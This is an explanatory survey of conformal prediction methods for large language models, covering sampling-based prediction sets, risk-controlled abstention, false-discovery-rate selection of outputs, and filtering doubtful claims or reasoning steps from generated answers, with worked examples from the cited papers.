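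Suppose that ε is 30% and that, with one combination, 20 of 100 calibration questions get a set with no acceptable answer. If the true miss rate were 30%, the number of failures would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 30. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good:

P(Binomial(100, 0.3) ≤ 20) ≈ 0.0165.

A higher true miss rate would make 20 or fewer failures even less likely. If the user accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad combination, this one passes.

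The risk grows if the user tests many combinations. Ten values for each of the three thresholds give 1,000 combinations, and if all of them had a true miss rate just above 30%, dozens could pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 100 combinations, each p-value must then be at most 0.0005, which allows only 15 failures in 100.

Quach and colleagues use a less demanding correction called *fixed sequence testing*. They use part of the calibration data to pick promising combinations and order them from most to least likely to pass. They then test the combinations in this order on the rest of the data, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad combination only if it approves the first bad one in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Among the combinations that pass, they choose one that gives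 small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, the method returns no usable thresholds.

Writing D for the calibration data and C(X) for the set, the resulting guarantee is

P( P(C(X) contains an acceptable answer | D) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk, 5% in the example. Like Vovk's bound on the miss rate, this limits the risk from an unlucky calibration set, whereas marginal coverage only averages over calibration sets. The extra protection makes the test stricter. With 100 calibration questions and a 30% tolerance, ordinary split conformal prediction would choose a threshold that misses 29 of them, while Learn then Test allows at most 22 failures even for a single combination. With 3,000 questions the difference shrinks to about 1.4 percentage points.

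### Tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, with δ = 0.05 and at most 20 samples per question.

| Task | Model | When an answer was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | It matched a radiologist's report on all 14 labels assigned by another model |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary was at least 0.35 |
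| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matched a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation |

They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits. The average miss rate was often close to the tolerance and never exceeded it. On TriviaQA, averaged over the range of tolerances, stopping according to the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as drawing the same number of samples for every question. On the two tasks with longer texts, a fixed number of samples gave sets of competitive size, but stopping when the best answer in the set was good enough wasted fewer samples after the first acceptable one.

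These results count an answer as acceptable if the admission function accepts it, even when a person would not. In one X-ray example, the method stopped after three reports because the third counted as acceptable, although it placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to human judgement if the admission function is stricter than a person would be, because a person would then accept every answer it accepts. An exact-match rule for trivia usually meets this condition, but the labels for X-ray reports do not.

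The method also assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source, which, as Quach and colleagues note, rules out conversations.

### Picking out reliable sentences

When a set contains several X-ray reports, the reader has to work out which one to believe. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second step that splits every report in the set into sentences and highlights those whose confidence score is at least γ. They use Learn then Test to choose γ so that, for a new question, all the highlighted sentences are correct with probability at least 1 − α. As before, this holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. A sentence counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence in the reference is at least 0.4.

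In the example with the misplaced scarring, the method highlighted the statement that the outline of the heart was normal and left out the scarring. For a harder X-ray, all five reports in the set were unacceptable, and the method highlighted nothing. An empty selection contains no errors, so it always satisfies the guarantee. To make the selection useful, Quach and colleagues choose the value of γ that keeps the most sentences on average. For news summaries, using a separate model to predict whether the article supported a sentence kept more correct material than using the summarising model's own probabilities. Later methods apply a similar idea to the claims within a single answer.

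### The error rate that a sampling limit allows

Limiting the number of samples sets a minimum miss rate. In the example where half the questions have a 5% chance of success per sample, all 20 samples fail on 36% of those questions, or 18% of all questions. No choice of thresholds can bring the miss rate below 18%, and filtering the samples can only raise it. For each limit, the achievable values of ε range from the error rate of always taking the maximum number of samples up to the error rate of taking just one.

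Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, measured this on MATH, a collection of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of the problems, so the floor was about 15%. Conformal language modeling found no valid thresholds at tolerances below 20%, and found them in every trial only from 25%. These tolerances are above the floor partly because the quality and similarity filters sometimes discard correct solutions. The method applies the same thresholds to every problem, so if it finds no valid ones, it returns nothing for any problem.

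Shahrokhi and colleagues propose a simpler method that predicts how many samples each question needs. For every calibration question, they draw up to M samples and record K, the position of the first acceptable answer, or M + 1 if there is none. The set for a new question contains an acceptable answer exactly when the number of samples is at least that question's K. The method therefore only needs an upper limit for K, which conformal prediction can provide with a single threshold.

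To make the limit depend on the question, they train a small model to predict f(x), the chance that one sample is acceptable. The toy calculation then gives an initial estimate of the number of samples needed,

q(x) = ln α / ln(1 − f(x)), rounded up.

This estimate would be right if f were. To correct for its errors, the method uses the nonconformity score max(0, K − q(x)), which is the number of samples by which the estimate fell short. It then adds the usual conformal threshold to q(x). Suppose α is 10%, the threshold is 2 and the limit is 25 samples. A question with a predicted success rate of 55% gets 3 + 2 = 5 samples, and one with 30% gets 7 + 2 = 9. One with 5% would need 45 + 2 = 47, which is over the limit, so the method returns no answer.

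The method can therefore return no answers to hard questions and still answer the others. On MATH, TriviaQA and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), the better of two versions still found an acceptable answer for at least 45% of questions at an error level of about 10%. It predicted the success rate from the internal state of Phi-2, a much smaller model, because GPT-4o-mini's was not accessible. At looser error levels, where both methods answered nearly every question, their sets were about the same size. The new method did less well on a programming benchmark for which the predictor had only 150 training examples.

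Under this guarantee, a refusal counts as covered, as if the method had returned every possible answer. Suppose the method declines 45% of questions, returns a set with an acceptable answer for another 45%, and returns a set without one for the remaining 10%. Its coverage is 90%, but 18% of the sets it returns contain no acceptable answer.

The coverage is also an average over questions. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) use the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to let the threshold vary with features of the question. They score each sampled answer with a separate verifier and keep those that pass the threshold. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty and a 10% error level, a single threshold missed more than 10% of the time on hard questions and less than 10% on easy ones. The varying threshold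 kept the miss rate close to 10% at every level.

### Conformal risk control

A set of sampled answers leaves the user to decide which one is right. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, consider this a practical weakness of conformal language modeling. A system could instead give one answer when that answer is likely to be right and say "I don't know" otherwise. *Conformal risk control*, developed by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, can set the cut-off between answering and saying "I don't know".

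The method extends split conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never increase as the threshold λ rises. Let Lₙ(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × Lₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. Like marginal coverage, this is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases.

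The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the new case, whose loss is unknown but can't exceed 1. If the user knew that loss, they could choose the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, every case has the same expected loss at that threshold, so the new case's expected loss would be at most α. The formula uses the maximum loss of 1 for the new case, which gives the same threshold or a higher one. A higher threshold never increases the loss, so the bound still holds. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

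### Declining to answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to decide when a language model should decline to answer. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. The model answers only if a confidence score is high enough, so raising the required score never increases the number of wrong answers.

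Suppose the score is the number of ten further samples that agree with the model's main answer, and the calibration set has 99 questions.

| Agreement required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 25 | 26% |
| 5 of 10 | 82 | 12 | 13% |
| 6 of 10 | 76 | 9 | 10% |
| 7 of 10 | 68 | 6 | 7% |

With α = 10%, the model answers when at least six samples agree. It answers 76 of the 99 questions and gets 9 wrong, so about 12% of the answers that users see are wrong. This still meets the 10% limit, because the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A system that declined half its questions could meet the same limit with 20% of its answers wrong.

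Conformal risk control cannot limit the share of wrong answers among those given, because a stricter threshold can raise that share. If 2 of 10 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 5 correct ones, the share rises from 20% to 40%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, a Google model. They generated the main answer at zero temperature, always taking the most probable token, and ten others with more randomness. They then asked the model how similar the answers were. For the *match count*, they had it compare the main answer with each of the others separately. For the *expected match count*, they asked it once how many of the ten matched the main answer and averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities. They compared both counts with the log-probability of the main answer.

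The questions in one dataset, Temporal Sequences, are about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where witnesses saw them during the day. The model often gives long answers to these questions. The table shows the results for α = 10% with 3,200 calibration questions. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Confidence score | Questions declined | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
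|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 11% |

The log-probability score made the model decline about twice as many questions without reducing errors. The probability of a long answer depends heavily on its length and wording, so it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the three scores performed similarly. None of them can detect an error the model makes consistently, because all the samples then give the same wrong answer.

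The error rates also depend on an automated check of which answers match the reference. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model rate the similarity of its answer to the correct one, and counted 7 out of 10 or higher as a match. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found four mistakes. From this they calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured, which for the expected match count would be about 13%, above the 10% limit. For TriviaQA they compared words instead, found no mistakes in 100 pairs and put the possible difference at 1 point. They used separate labelled data to set the similarity and abstention thresholds. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes choosing both at once from a single calibration set.

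### Limiting errors among the answers given

A doctor who reads only the reports that a system has approved wants to know what share of them are wrong. *Conformal alignment*, a method by Gui and colleagues, selects some outputs from a new batch to use without further checks and leaves the rest for human experts. It guarantees a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those selected. If the method selects nothing, the share counts as zero.

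The user starts with examples whose outputs are already known to be acceptable or not. Some of them serve to train a small model that predicts whether an output is acceptable, and the rest form the calibration set. Each new output then gets the p-value

(1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs with a prediction at least as high) / (n + 1).

If there are 99 calibration outputs and four unacceptable ones have predictions at least as high as the new output's, the new output's p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5/100. A small p-value means that few unacceptable outputs had predictions as high as the new one's.

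The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard correction for multiple tests, decides how many outputs to select. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most αk/m, and selects the first k. Suppose that α is 20% and ten new outputs have these p-values:

0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52

The cut-offs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 0.20. The fifth p-value is below its cut-off of 0.10, and every later p-value is above its cut-off, so the method selects five outputs. On average over many such batches, at most 20% of the selected outputs are unacceptable, though a particular batch may contain more.

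Gui and colleagues applied the method to X-ray reports and to answers that OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat gave to questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. They selected the question-answering outputs from batches of 500 and counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against a reference was at least 0.3. They report that a simple predictor trained on a moderate number of examples was enough to identify trustworthy outputs accurately.

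The quality of the predictor affects how many outputs the method selects, but not whether the guarantee holds. If the predictor can't distinguish good outputs from bad ones, bad outputs in the calibration set will also have high predictions, so the p-values will be large and the method will select few outputs or none. Even with a good predictor, the method will select few outputs if the language model rarely produces acceptable ones.

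## Removing doubtful claims from a generated answer

Most of the methods in the previous section accept or reject an answer as a whole, but a long biography with one wrong date may be right about everything else. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete the doubtful statements and keep the rest, a method they call *conformal factuality*. The user gets one shorter answer and, with a chosen probability, a reference source supports everything left in it.

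### Treating an answer as a set

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the correct answer, so the method first needs a way to treat a piece of text as a set. Mohri and Hashimoto use *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They let an answer y stand for the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

An answer stands for a set of statements, and it is correct exactly when that set contains the reference. Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born and the reference is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is correct because it stands for every statement that places his birth somewhere in Kentucky, including the reference. The answer "Louisville, Kentucky" is wrong because it stands for a smaller set that doesn't include the reference.

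Making an answer vaguer enlarges the set of statements that entail it. Every statement entails a reply that makes no claim, so that reply can't be wrong, and it plays the same role as a prediction set containing every possible answer. The method can therefore start with the model's full answer and make it vaguer until the set is large enough. It never has to list the set, which avoids the problem of scoring every possible text.

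The reference can be a single correct answer or a body of knowledge, such as the Wikipedia pages on a subject. The guarantee depends on that choice and on whoever judges what the reference entails.

### The filtering procedure

Mohri and Hashimoto use a program to split an answer into self-contained statements, called *sub-claims*, and make the answer vaguer by deleting some of them. Each sub-claim gets a confidence score, which is high when the statement is probably true.

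1. Split each of the n calibration answers into sub-claims and score them.
2. Have a person mark each sub-claim as supported by the reference or not.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest safe threshold. A threshold is safe if deleting everything that scores below it removes all the unsupported sub-claims, and if the same is true of every higher threshold.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
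5. Split and score each new answer, delete the sub-claims that score below this threshold, and merge the others into readable text.

An answer's nonconformity score is its lowest safe threshold. Suppose thresholds go up in steps of 0.01 and a calibration answer has four sub-claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.40. If only the third is unsupported, the lowest safe threshold is 0.62, which also removes the supported sub-claim that scored 0.40. If every sub-claim is supported, the lowest safe threshold is 0.

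Suppose nine calibration answers have these lowest safe thresholds:

0, 0.18, 0.27, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.62, 0.71, 0.88

For α = 0.2, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the method uses the eighth smallest value, 0.71. The table shows this applied to an invented biography: "Anna Berg (born 1931) was a Norwegian painter who studied in Paris and won the state prize in 1968."

| Sub-claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
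| Anna Berg was a painter | 0.97 | kept |
| Anna Berg was Norwegian | 0.93 | kept |
| Anna Berg was born in 1931 | 0.74 | kept |
| Anna Berg studied in Paris | 0.66 | deleted |
| Anna Berg won the state prize in 1968 | 0.35 | deleted |

The merged answer is "Anna Berg was a Norwegian painter, born in 1931."

This answer has a lowest safe threshold of its own, which the user does not know. By the rank argument, it is among the eight lowest of the ten with a probability of at least 8/10, and in that case 0.71 is safe for this answer too. In general, if the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable,

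P(the reference supports every remaining sub-claim) ≥ 1 − α.

A filtered answer fails if any sub-claim left in it is false, but deleting a true sub-claim never counts as a failure. If Berg was born in 1932, the filtered biography fails even though two of its three sub-claims are right.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version, which requires the reference to support only a chosen share of the remaining sub-claims, such as 90%. Raising the threshold can then lower that share. If the reference supports nine of ten sub-claims and the filter deletes one of those nine, the share falls from 90% to about 89%. Step 3 therefore checks every higher threshold as well. In their experiments, the looser requirement kept few additional sub-claims.

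The guarantee for the final text also assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims. If a program merged "she moved to Paris" and "she won a prize" into "she won a prize in Paris", it would add a claim that nobody had scored. The assumption lets a person label each sub-claim once instead of judging every possible shortened version of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of sub-claims next to the merged text so that they can check it.

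### First experiments with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They took 50 inputs from each of three collections: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (math problems). They also used GPT-4 to split each answer into sub-claims and to merge the ones that remained after filtering. They labelled the sub-claims by hand because they had found many errors in earlier labels from paid online workers. They counted subjective statements as supported and unverifiable ones as unsupported.

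They compared two practical ways of scoring a sub-claim. In one, they asked GPT-4 directly how confident it was. In the other, *frequency scoring*, they generated five more answers to the same question and had GPT-4 count how many supported the sub-claim. For comparison, they tried random scores, scores based on the order of the sub-claims, and ideal scores taken from the human labels. Frequency scoring gave the most promising results, and the table shows their approximate values.

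| Collection | Fully supported answers before filtering | After filtering | Sub-claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | 10% |

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of fully supported answers was close to the target on average and varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. With only 25 answers in each half, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for an 80% target and 0.07 for a 90% target. About half of that variance comes from testing on so few answers, and the rest comes from choosing the threshold on so few.

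The filter at α = 0.2 removed about half the sub-claims from most biographies. For one Colombian athlete it removed all of them, and the output was an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. In a MATH problem on evaluating i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i and answered 3i. The filter removed this error and left i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but unfinished.

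Later work has applied the same filter to other kinds of answers. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it on answers that a model writes after several rounds of document search.

### Steps that depend on deleted steps

In another biography, of the Indian para-athlete Sharad Kumar, the filter deleted the sentence about his polio but kept the statement that he pursued sport "despite his condition". A reader can probably guess what is missing there, but a missing step in a mathematical argument can make the rest impossible to follow or check.

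*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard than the truth of each sub-claim. An answer has *coherent factuality* if a reader can deduce every claim in it from the earlier claims, the question and the reference. The paper leaves "deduce" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

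Their method uses a *deducibility graph*, which records the earlier steps each step depends on. The table is based on one of their examples, in which a model must find p + q from points on a straight line. The last two steps are wrong, since q is −21.5. The risk scores are invented, and a high score here means a step is probably wrong. The cut-off is 0.4.

| Step | Depends on | Risk | Filter by score alone | Filter with the graph |
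|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | | 0.1 | kept | kept |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | | 0.5 | deleted | deleted |
| 3. So −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 | 0.2 | kept | deleted |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | 0.3 | kept | deleted |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | | 0.2 | kept | kept |
| 6. So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 | 0.3 | kept | kept |
| 7. So q = −16.5 | 6 | 0.7 | deleted | deleted |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 | 4, 7 | 0.8 | deleted | deleted |

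Filtering by score alone leaves step 3 without the expression it uses. The new method first deletes the steps that score above the cut-off, then any step that depends, directly or indirectly, on a deleted step. Gradually raising the cut-off produces a series of increasingly long candidate answers. For each calibration answer, the method records the risk level at which the first incoherent candidate appears. It then uses the conformal quantile of these levels to set the cut-off for new answers.

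Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried averaging each step's own risk with the median risk of the steps that depend on it. Step 2 would have a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the three steps that build on it have a median risk of 0.3. This version kept more claims when the target was strict.

The method was tested on GPT-4's earlier MATH answers, with graphs drawn by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. About 90% of the filtered answers were coherent and correct, and the filtering kept close to 80% of the claims. Filtering by score alone missed its targets under the stricter definition. Applying the graph only after the original filter did produce coherent answers, but it often overshot the target and deleted more claims than necessary.

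The answers left after coherent filtering were also more useful to the model. GPT-4's original error rate on the problems was 28%. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the filtered answers for α = 0.05 and asked it to complete them, the error rate fell to 10% with coherent filtering but only to 26% with the original filter. At α = 0.15, the rates were 14% and 19%.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice. If people judge the coherence of the candidate answers directly, the lower limit of 1 − α holds even when the graphs are wrong. It takes less work to label each step once, assuming its ancestors are true, and use the graph to determine which candidates are coherent, but a wrong graph can then make an incoherent answer count as coherent. On MATH, thresholds based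 on these step labels also met their targets when people judged the answers directly.

The quality of the graphs depended on the model that generated them. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten graphs each from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and found that all ten of GPT-4o's were valid but only four of Llama's were. GPT-4o performed poorly on long answers, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because most facts about a person do not follow from one another.

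### Training the scorer through the filter

Frequency scoring works badly when a correct argument is unusual. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe a solution with 12 claims, all correct, that used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely chose this approach when it solved the problem again, so key steps got a frequency of zero. At α = 0.06, the graph filter deleted all 12 claims when it used frequency scores, but kept nine when it used a trained scorer.

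The scorer is a logistic regression on up to 30 features of each claim, including its frequency, its position in the graph and whether it is consistent with the steps before it. To train it, Hittesdorf and colleagues replace the filter's yes-or-no decisions with degrees of membership, as Stutz and colleagues did for image classifiers. They combine each claim's degree with those of its ancestors in a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a claim at 0.9 with one ancestor at 0.1 gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so one doubtful ancestor lowers the degree of every claim that depends on it. Training maximises the number of true claims that the filter keeps. After training, the user goes back to the exact filter, which provides the guarantee.

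The test used 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, which averaged 7.3 claims. At error levels from 0.05 to 0.08, the trained scorer met the coverage target and kept 60–105% more claims than the earlier method. The largest gain, 141%, came at an error level of 0.03, where the average rose from 0.73 claims to 1.76. However, coverage was slightly below the target, and 1.76 claims is only about a quarter of a solution. Results were more mixed on FELM, a collection with shorter arguments. The trained scorer met the coverage target at nine of ten error levels and kept more claims than the earlier method at six of those nine.

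Hittesdorf and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the same features to predict which claims were correct, and used its output as the score instead. At strict error levels, the filter then kept almost no claims. A likely reason is that the cut-off depends on the false claims with the lowest risk scores. A few false claims with very low scores can therefore make the filter remove most claims, even if the classifier is accurate on average.

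### Keeping the start of a reasoning trace

Many current models write out a *reasoning trace*, a series of steps leading to the final answer. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, CROP, that needs no graph because it keeps only the beginning of the trace. CROP gives every step a risk score and ends the trace just before the first step whose score is above the cut-off.

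Raising the cut-off can only lengthen the retained part, so it never removes an error already there. Conformal risk control therefore applies, with a loss of 1 if the retained part contains an error and 0 otherwise. CROP uses the highest cut-off that this method allows, which keeps the probability of an error in the retained part of a new trace at or below α. Only whole traces have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a trace may depend on one another in any way.

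In one example, a boy has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model has to find the chance of drawing a water card. It correctly calculates that he started with 90 cards and has 32 water cards left, but then gives the new total as 104 instead of 96. That step has a risk of 0.473, above the cut-off of 0.156, so CROP stops before it. The final answer of 31% has a risk of 0.000, presumably because it follows from the wrong total, so filtering by score alone would have kept it. Given only the retained steps, a model found the correct answer, 33%.

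The drawback is that a single doubtful step removes everything after it, including steps that do not depend on it. In the straight-line example, CROP would keep only step 1, while the graph filter would also keep steps 5 and 6. This also affects the choice of scorer. Cheung and colleagues found that a scorer that better separated right steps from wrong ones overall could still keep less of each trace, because one high score near the start cuts the trace short.

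At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems, while a method that keeps either the whole trace or nothing kept 95.8%. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method kept 77.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers then gave the retained steps to four models and asked them to solve the problems in both collections. They compared this with giving the models only the question, the full trace, or the output of the all-or-nothing method. CROP led to higher accuracy than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations of model and collection. The two largest gains, both on arithmetic, were more than 5 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, CROP did about one point worse than the best alternative on both collections. For traces with errors, accuracy was about 20 points higher than with the full trace when CROP stopped immediately before the first error,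 but about 20 points lower than with the question alone when it went past the error.

### Stopping during generation

The filters described so far run only after the answer is complete. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a score with the threshold while the model is still writing, and stops generation when the score exceeds it. The score combines a learned estimate of the risk in the partial answer with a penalty λ for each claim.

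The penalty is meant to make the score rise with every step. Otherwise the score could cross the threshold and later fall back below it, and the proof would fail. The user has to choose a λ large enough to prevent this. Wang and colleagues chose λ using the calibration data, although the usual proof requires the score to be fixed before anyone looks at those data.

The method offers two kinds of guarantee. *No-false* coverage means that the output contains no false claims. For each calibration answer with an error, the method finds the smallest partial answer that includes a false claim. The threshold is the α quantile of these partial answers' scores. *No-miss* coverage means that the output contains every true claim from the full answer, though it also lets some false ones through. Its threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the scores at which the last true claim appears. The table shows averages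 over 100 runs with a 90% target.

| Data | No-false coverage | Claims kept | No-miss coverage | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 35% | 89.4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 27% | 90.2% | 4% |
| World-knowledge questions | 89.9% | 25% | 90.0% | 10% |

Excluding all false claims removed an average of at least 65% of each answer, and little could be removed if all the true claims had to be kept.

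Wang and colleagues also used the threshold to decide when a model should reconsider its reasoning. They compared this method with filtering after generation, testing three small models on MATH and GSM8K. For each test, they measured the share of wrong answers that became right, minus the share of right answers that became wrong. The difference averaged 18.77 percentage points with their method and was negative in all six tests with filtering after generation. Two of the models answered only 50 GSM8K questions each, and the researchers judged correctness against answers the models had produced by rethinking the problem.

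The paper describes the 18.77 points as an improvement in reasoning accuracy, but the two shares have different denominators, since one is a share of the wrong answers and the other is a share of the right ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the method corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong. If 80% of the model's answers had been right at first, the method would have corrected about 9% of all answers and made about 13% wrong, so accuracy would have fallen by about 4 percentage points.

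## What filtering costs and where its guarantee weakens

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success, so a filter that empties many answers can meet its target and still be of little use. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that expose this problem. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and the model uses them to write its answer.

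Suppose a filter processes 100 answers. It leaves 40 empty, 50 with only supported claims and 10 with at least one unsupported claim. Suppose also that 70 of the original answers contained enough correct information to answer the question, and 35 of the filtered ones still do. The measures then have these values:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, counting empty answers as factual | (40 + 50)/100 | 90% |
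| Non-empty rate | 60/100 | 60% |
| Factuality of the non-empty answers | 50/60 | 83% |
| Sufficient correctness | 35/100 | 35% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | 35/70 | 50% |

The conformal guarantee applies only to the first row. The last row separates the filter's effect from the model's own failures, because a filter can't add information that the original answer lacked. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on biographies, every scoring method they compared kept only a limited share of the true claims when the factuality target was high.

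### Learning a score that keeps more claims

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured how much content the filter removes from medical answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered questions from MedLFQA, a benchmark that combines four sets of health questions. With a 90% target and frequency scoring, the filter kept an average of 24% of the sub-claims. It removed almost all of the answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

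The filter removes so much because its scores do not separate true claims from false ones well. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores for each claim: its frequency in repeated answers, the model's stated confidence in it, its position in the answer, and the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the claim is true or false. They learned the weights that let the filter keep the most claims, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at the same target.

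Learning the weights is difficult because they affect the threshold as well as the scores. Suppose a claim's score is half its frequency plus half its stated confidence. The threshold has to be just above the score of a false claim in one calibration answer, which has a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, so the threshold is about 0.75. A true claim in a new answer, with a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.66, scores 0.73, so the filter deletes it. If frequency gets a weight of 0.6 and confidence 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.72 and the true claim's score rises to 0.744, so the filter keeps it.

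Stutz and colleagues' conformal training accounts for such changes when there is a single threshold. Cherian and colleagues extend the idea to thresholds that vary with features of the question and answer, which they fit with the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues. A regression with d coefficients normally passes exactly through d of the calibration scores, and those d scores determine the threshold for every new question:

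threshold(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ S_B(θ).

Here θ denotes the weights, Φ(x) the features of the new case, Φ_B the features of the d calibration answers, and S_B(θ) their nonconformity scores. A small change in the weights usually changes the scores of these d answers but not which answers are used, so the derivative of the threshold is the same expression with S_B(θ) replaced by its derivative. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights, using degrees of membership instead of a yes-or-no decision to keep a claim.

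Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 questions for this training and for choosing error levels. They calibrated the final filter on 2,354 other questions, which preserves the guarantee. In a simulation with numerical outcomes, they compared their training method with one that assumes a single threshold. The single-threshold method sometimes produced shorter intervals, but its coverage was very poor where the outcomes varied most. Their method kept coverage close to the target there.

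### A separate probability for each answer

Even with the learned score, filtering at a 90% target removed 61% of the medical claims on average. Cherian and colleagues' second method, *level-adaptive conformal prediction*, adjusts the error level for each answer based on how much text the user wants to keep. It then reports the corresponding probability that the filtered answer contains no unsupported claim. For the shingles question, it kept almost the whole answer and reported a probability of 63%.

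The method works as follows for a goal of keeping at least 70% of the claims:

1. Run the filter at many error levels on a separate set of answers. For each answer, record the lowest error level from which the filter always keeps at least 70% of the claims.
2. Fit a function α(x) that predicts this level from features of the question and answer.
3. Calibrate the filter on fresh data, using each example's own level α(Xᵢ) in the pinball loss.
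4. Filter the new answer and report the probability 1 − α(x).

In step 2, Cherian and colleagues estimated the 0.85 quantile of the recorded levels, so that about 85% of answers would meet the 70% goal. They also restricted α(x) to between 0.1 and 0.5 to avoid reporting probabilities too low to be useful. In the medical experiment, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The learned score did not increase retention further in this experiment, but it let the method report higher probabilities for the same retention.

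These probabilities are calibrated within ranges. Let p be the probability that the method reports, I a range such as 70–75%, and G a group of questions. With suitable features in the regression, the randomised version of the method satisfies

P(no unsupported claim | p in I, question in G) = E[p | p in I, question in G].

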